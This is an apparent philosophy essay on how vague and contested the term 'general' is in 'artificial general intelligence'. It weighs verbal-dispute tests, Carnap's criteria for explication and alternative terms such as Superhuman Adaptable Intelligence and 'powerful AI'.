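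When a word combines several dimensions, even comparisons can be vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden imagine that Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart. They compare him with a long series of possible Suzys, all with somewhat worse muscles and joints than his, and each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but there is no clear point in the series where the answer changes. "Taller than", which involves only one dimension, isn't vague in this way. We could build a similar series by comparing a broad system that learns slowly with narrower systems, each of which learns slightly faster than the one before. So replacing "general" with "more general than", as Goertzel did, doesn't always remove the vagueness.

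Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss the further problem that a concept's dimensions may need different types of scale. Breadth might be measured as a percentage of tasks and adaptability in hours, and the meaning of "general" doesn't determine how many percentage points an hour is worth.

### Does "general" have to mean "universal"?

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term AGI because they think every definition of it fails. They argue that a definition sets an impossible goal if it covers everything computable and isn't really about generality if it covers less. François Chollet writes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction in terms.

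Their argument treats "general" as an *absolute* adjective. Van Rooij's *Vagueness and linguistics* gives "flat" as an example of an absolute adjective and "tall" as a relative one, and Kennedy's *Vagueness and Grammar* analyses the same contrast. If one table is flatter than another, the other isn't perfectly flat, whereas the shorter of two people may still be tall.

In everyday English, "general" is mostly a matter of degree, like "tall". A general practitioner refers some patients to surgeons, and a general store doesn't stock everything. One store can be more general than another, and both still count as general. In mathematics, however, a formula that holds in general holds in every case, and a single exception refutes it. Like "flat" but unlike "tall", "general" can be modified by "fully", so the scale has a maximum, even if ordinary speakers don't require a system to reach it.

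"General" therefore does have an absolute sense, which suits Legg and Hutter's measure. But the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues mark as inconsistent use the relative sense. Something can be "general in a limited sense" without contradiction, just as "everyone" can mean everyone on the guest list.

They expect the objection that this is only semantics, and reply that semantics matters a great deal in defining a field's end goal. They fear that people who believe humans are general will aim only at copying humans. That is a good reason to include tasks humans can't do, but anyone can add those tasks to the domain and keep the word "general".

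### Two tests for arguments about words

William James described a dispute about whether a man goes round a squirrel if he walks around a tree while the squirrel, on the trunk, keeps the tree between them. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means getting behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so the dispute ends once they distinguish the two meanings.

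Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. To find out whether a dispute is verbal, he suggests these steps:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where settling it would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If there isn't, it is verbal, unless the ban has left too few words to state the issue.

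Eliezer Yudkowsky gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). Two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound in an empty forest should stop using the word "sound". One will then say that there are vibrations in the air and the other that nobody hears anything, and both are right. *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* explains that the aim is to describe the thing itself instead of finding a synonym.

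Banning a word can also reveal disagreement among people who think they agree. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say AI was coming within thirty years, and would then find that they expected quite different things. In 2026, Greg Brockman and Blaise Agüera y Arcas could both say that AGI is here, but Brockman would mean Astra or a model close to it, while Agüera y Arcas would mean language models from years earlier.

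Both tests are useful for an argument that runs together several senses of "general": brains are universal, so they are general, so an artificial general system can do any job. Without the words "universal" and "general", it becomes:

- Given the right instructions and unlimited time and memory, a brain could carry out any computation.
- So people can learn a wide range of tasks within a lifetime.
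- So a machine that can learn a wide range of tasks can do every job to an employer's standard.

Neither "so" is justified. The first fails because a computer with no software satisfies the first statement but can't learn anything. The second fails because the last statement replaces "a wide range" with "every" and learning with doing. The argument would also apply to people, who have the brains in question, but its conclusion is false of them, since most plumbers, for example, can't give an anaesthetic.

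Chalmers suggests numbering the senses when a word has several. If general<sub>1</sub> means universal, general<sub>2</sub> means able to learn a wide range of tasks, and general<sub>3</sub> means able to do every job now, the argument is that brains are general<sub>1</sub>, so they are general<sub>2</sub>, so a general<sub>2</sub> machine is general<sub>3</sub>. Numbering the senses makes it obvious that each step needs its own evidence.

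Suppose Ana accepts the conclusion and Ben rejects it. Without the banned words, they might find that they disagree about whether an assistant could learn a firm's payroll in a week. A week's trial could settle that factual disagreement. If they agree about payroll and every other job, they are only arguing about a word. They can probably describe what they disagree about without the banned words, since English has plenty of other words for jobs, deadlines and mistakes.

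*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects, on other grounds, a related argument that AI can replace people. That argument relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, roughly that a Turing machine can efficiently simulate any realistic computer. The paper replies that even a machine with all the computing capacity of a brain would differ from a person in how it interprets things, in its place in society and in its relation to shared norms. These differences matter in a judge's work, which includes being answerable for the verdict, but much less in checking invoices. We would therefore have to examine jobs one at a time, which the argument from universality was supposed to make unnecessary.

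### When a dispute about a word matters

A verbal dispute can have serious consequences. Chalmers mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether the contract has been kept depends on what counts as an argument. Similarly, Microsoft's old licence depended on what counted as AGI, and duties under European law still depend on what counts as "significant generality".

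Words that praise or condemn have consequences too, as Chalmers notes of "torture" and "terrorism". The philosopher W. B. Gallie held that competent speakers never stop disagreeing about some terms in politics and art, which he called *essentially contested concepts*, because these terms both describe and evaluate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds several features of such concepts in "intelligence" and "general intelligence", and predicts that better evidence about AI systems alone won't end the dispute.

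That paper also used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a strong claim under several families of definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It failed under those based on psychological tests, efficient learning or a classification of capabilities, and there wasn't enough evidence to judge it under economic definitions. The author did all the scoring alone, so other people might score some cases differently. Still, the results are consistent with a partly verbal dispute, because someone could accept all the evidence and reach opposite verdicts under two of the definitions.

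### What Carnap would ask of a replacement

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls AGI a defective concept in the sense of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who described how to replace a vague concept with a better one. He called this *explication* and set four criteria:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- **Exactness:** clear rules govern its use.
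- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people to state general laws or reach other useful results.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap used "fish" as an example. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Zoologists adopted a concept that excludes whales. It was less similar to the everyday concept, but it let them say much more about the animals it still covered. Whether a concept is fruitful depends on its purpose. For claims about AI, being fruitful includes helping people test a claim and see what follows from it.

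### New names for the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure SAI by how fast a system learns. They also say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable.

SAI is consistent, since it isn't claimed to be general. But taken literally it isn't feasible. A careful person already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can learn to get better results against a perfect opponent. The paper's abstract avoids the problem by using a different definition, which covers only "anything important" that humans can do.

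SAI then depends on the word "important" to determine which tasks count, as AGI depended on an unstated task domain. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined usefulness or importance. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, and call the choice between them largely separate from their argument. But the choice can decide whether a system qualifies. Sitting with a dying relative is usually unpaid, though most people think it matters. Designing a more addictive slot machine pays well, though many people would rather nobody did it. A system that could learn only one of these would pass under one standard and fail under the other. Like AGI, SAI can't be assessed without a list of tasks, because how fast a system learns depends on what it has to learn.

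Yudkowsky warned people who ban a word against inventing a new one to replace it. SAI is one such new word, though it is at least clearly about learning. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) offers another. It also observes that rival definitions may use the same word to answer different questions, which is a good reason to doubt that any single new name could replace them all.

Forecasters have had more success with names for specific outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition. It describes alternatives, including one that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2021: a process that automates scientific and technological advancement. A system could meet this target and still be very bad at bookkeeping, so the target isn't equivalent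 to AGI, but it is more useful to someone who wants to know when research will speed up.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in "most relevant fields" and able to work alone for days or weeks. Like "important", "relevant" leaves open which fields count, although Amodei names some, including biology, programming and writing.

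One reason to separate power from generality is that a specialized mind could be more powerful than a general one. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from about 2014, scores hypothetical minds on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to get each mind's power. A mind that scores 10 on each has a power of 1,000, and one that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If the two are equally hard to build, the specialist is more dangerous. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people worried about dangerous AI shouldn't look only for general systems.

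### Keeping half of the term, or giving up the goal

Dhar and colleagues would keep "generality" and drop "intelligence". They object to the assumptions, often attached to "intelligence", that a fixed set of tasks can represent a system's ability and that success comes from a single underlying property. They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first designs for all three sports. The second designs only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third assumes that an "athletic intelligence" underlies all three, but Dhar and colleagues say that no finite description of it could fit such different sports.

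Their own definition doesn't support that conclusion. It allows the description to be any list of numbers, with a separate rule for each sport that turns the list into a score. The robot's three scores therefore always qualify as a description, with each rule simply picking out one score. This is true whether or not the robot has a common ability, so the example can't refute the idea that it does.

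They have better evidence from real models, since one that scores higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles doesn't always do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. This is a good reason not to treat a puzzle score as a measure of overall quality. Dropping "intelligence" would also remove the more flattering word in the term. But that leaves "generality", which they use in two senses. They want testers to choose a fresh, representative sample of tasks as uses change, but someone still has to decide what the sample should represent.

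*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that researchers who promise a general tool can put off deciding what the tool is for. It calls this "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that programmers have to fix later. The paper lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, including variety of tasks, success on unseen data, a general language for stating problems, and whether the results surprise people. It asks the field to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI and to involve more of the people whom AI will affect.

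The paper considers the reply that a better definition would be enough, and grants that the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues avoid some of the problems. Its strongest answer is that "intelligence" and "generality" sound beneficial however they are defined, so people will go on attaching their hopes and fears to them. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", for example, came with no definition, and newspapers repeated it anyway. However, the paper's proposed unifying goal, supporting and benefiting human beings, is at least as vague as AGI. People who buy or regulate AI would also still need words for what a system can do, even if nobody were aiming at generality.

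Graded levels keep the term "AGI" but replace its single threshold with several. This helps with the kind of vagueness that "tall" has, because people can argue about a particular level instead of about AGI as a whole. It doesn't help when people mean different things by the term, since one scale can't correctly place both a fast learner that knows little and a broad system that learns nothing. The labels can also mislead. Morris and colleagues call their lowest general level "Emerging AGI", so a company whose model is slightly better than an unskilled person could advertise it as a form of AGI.

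### Keeping the word without a theory

On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares keep the term "general intelligence" while admitting that there is no mature formal theory of generality. They think we are even further from a precise definition of generality than from one of intelligence. But they point out that people are plainly more general than fruit flies, and that we can learn from such clear cases before we have a theory.

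The history of "warm", another of Carnap's examples, supports them up to a point. People could tell ice from boiling water long before thermometers let them correct some of their judgments, such as the impression that metal is colder than wood in the same room. But scientists also had to split the concept. In the eighteenth century Joseph Black showed that melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer, so the amount of heat and the temperature had to be two quantities. Breadth and adaptability may likewise need separate treatment, because one can change while the other stays the same.

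In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared AGI to a region whose borders matter only on arrival. Someone driving from Hamburg to the Alps doesn't need to know exactly where the Alps begin. This is a good defence of the word as researchers used it in 2002, when every system was far from AGI on any definition. It helps less now that some people say AGI has been reached. It also assumes that everyone has the same goal in mind. In the spring of 2026, the leading models clearly met definitions based on coding and other office skills, but had made very little progress on ARC-AGI-3.

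### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "general" without qualification | High | Low | Marks a contrast with single-task systems, but doesn't help to test claims | High |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Medium; about learning only | Low until someone lists the important tasks | Draws attention to the speed of learning | Medium |
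| "Generality" without "intelligence" | High | High once someone fixes the sense, tasks and weights | Helps to compare models | High |
| Many specific goals instead of AGI | Low, deliberately | High if the goals really are specific | Helps to plan research, but not to describe systems | Low |
| "Powerful AI" | Medium | Medium | Helps to discuss effects on the world | Medium |
| Graded levels of AGI | High | Medium | Helps to track performance | Medium |
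| Separate terms for the six senses | High; each matches an existing use | High with a full specification | Helps to test claims and expose bad inferences | Low |

Separate terms are the most exact and the most useful for testing claims, which matters most when money or safety depends on the result. They also prevent mistakes in fields outside AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence. It lists the common factor, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and efficient learning as ways of defining that one concept, but each would need different evidence.

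Splitting the word leaves six terms instead of one, but a speaker seldom needs more than one or two at a time. A company can say that its assistant has breadth in office work without mentioning universality. "General" is still good enough for the name of a research society or a remark that chatbots are more general than Deep Blue, because neither use requires deciding exactly which systems qualify.
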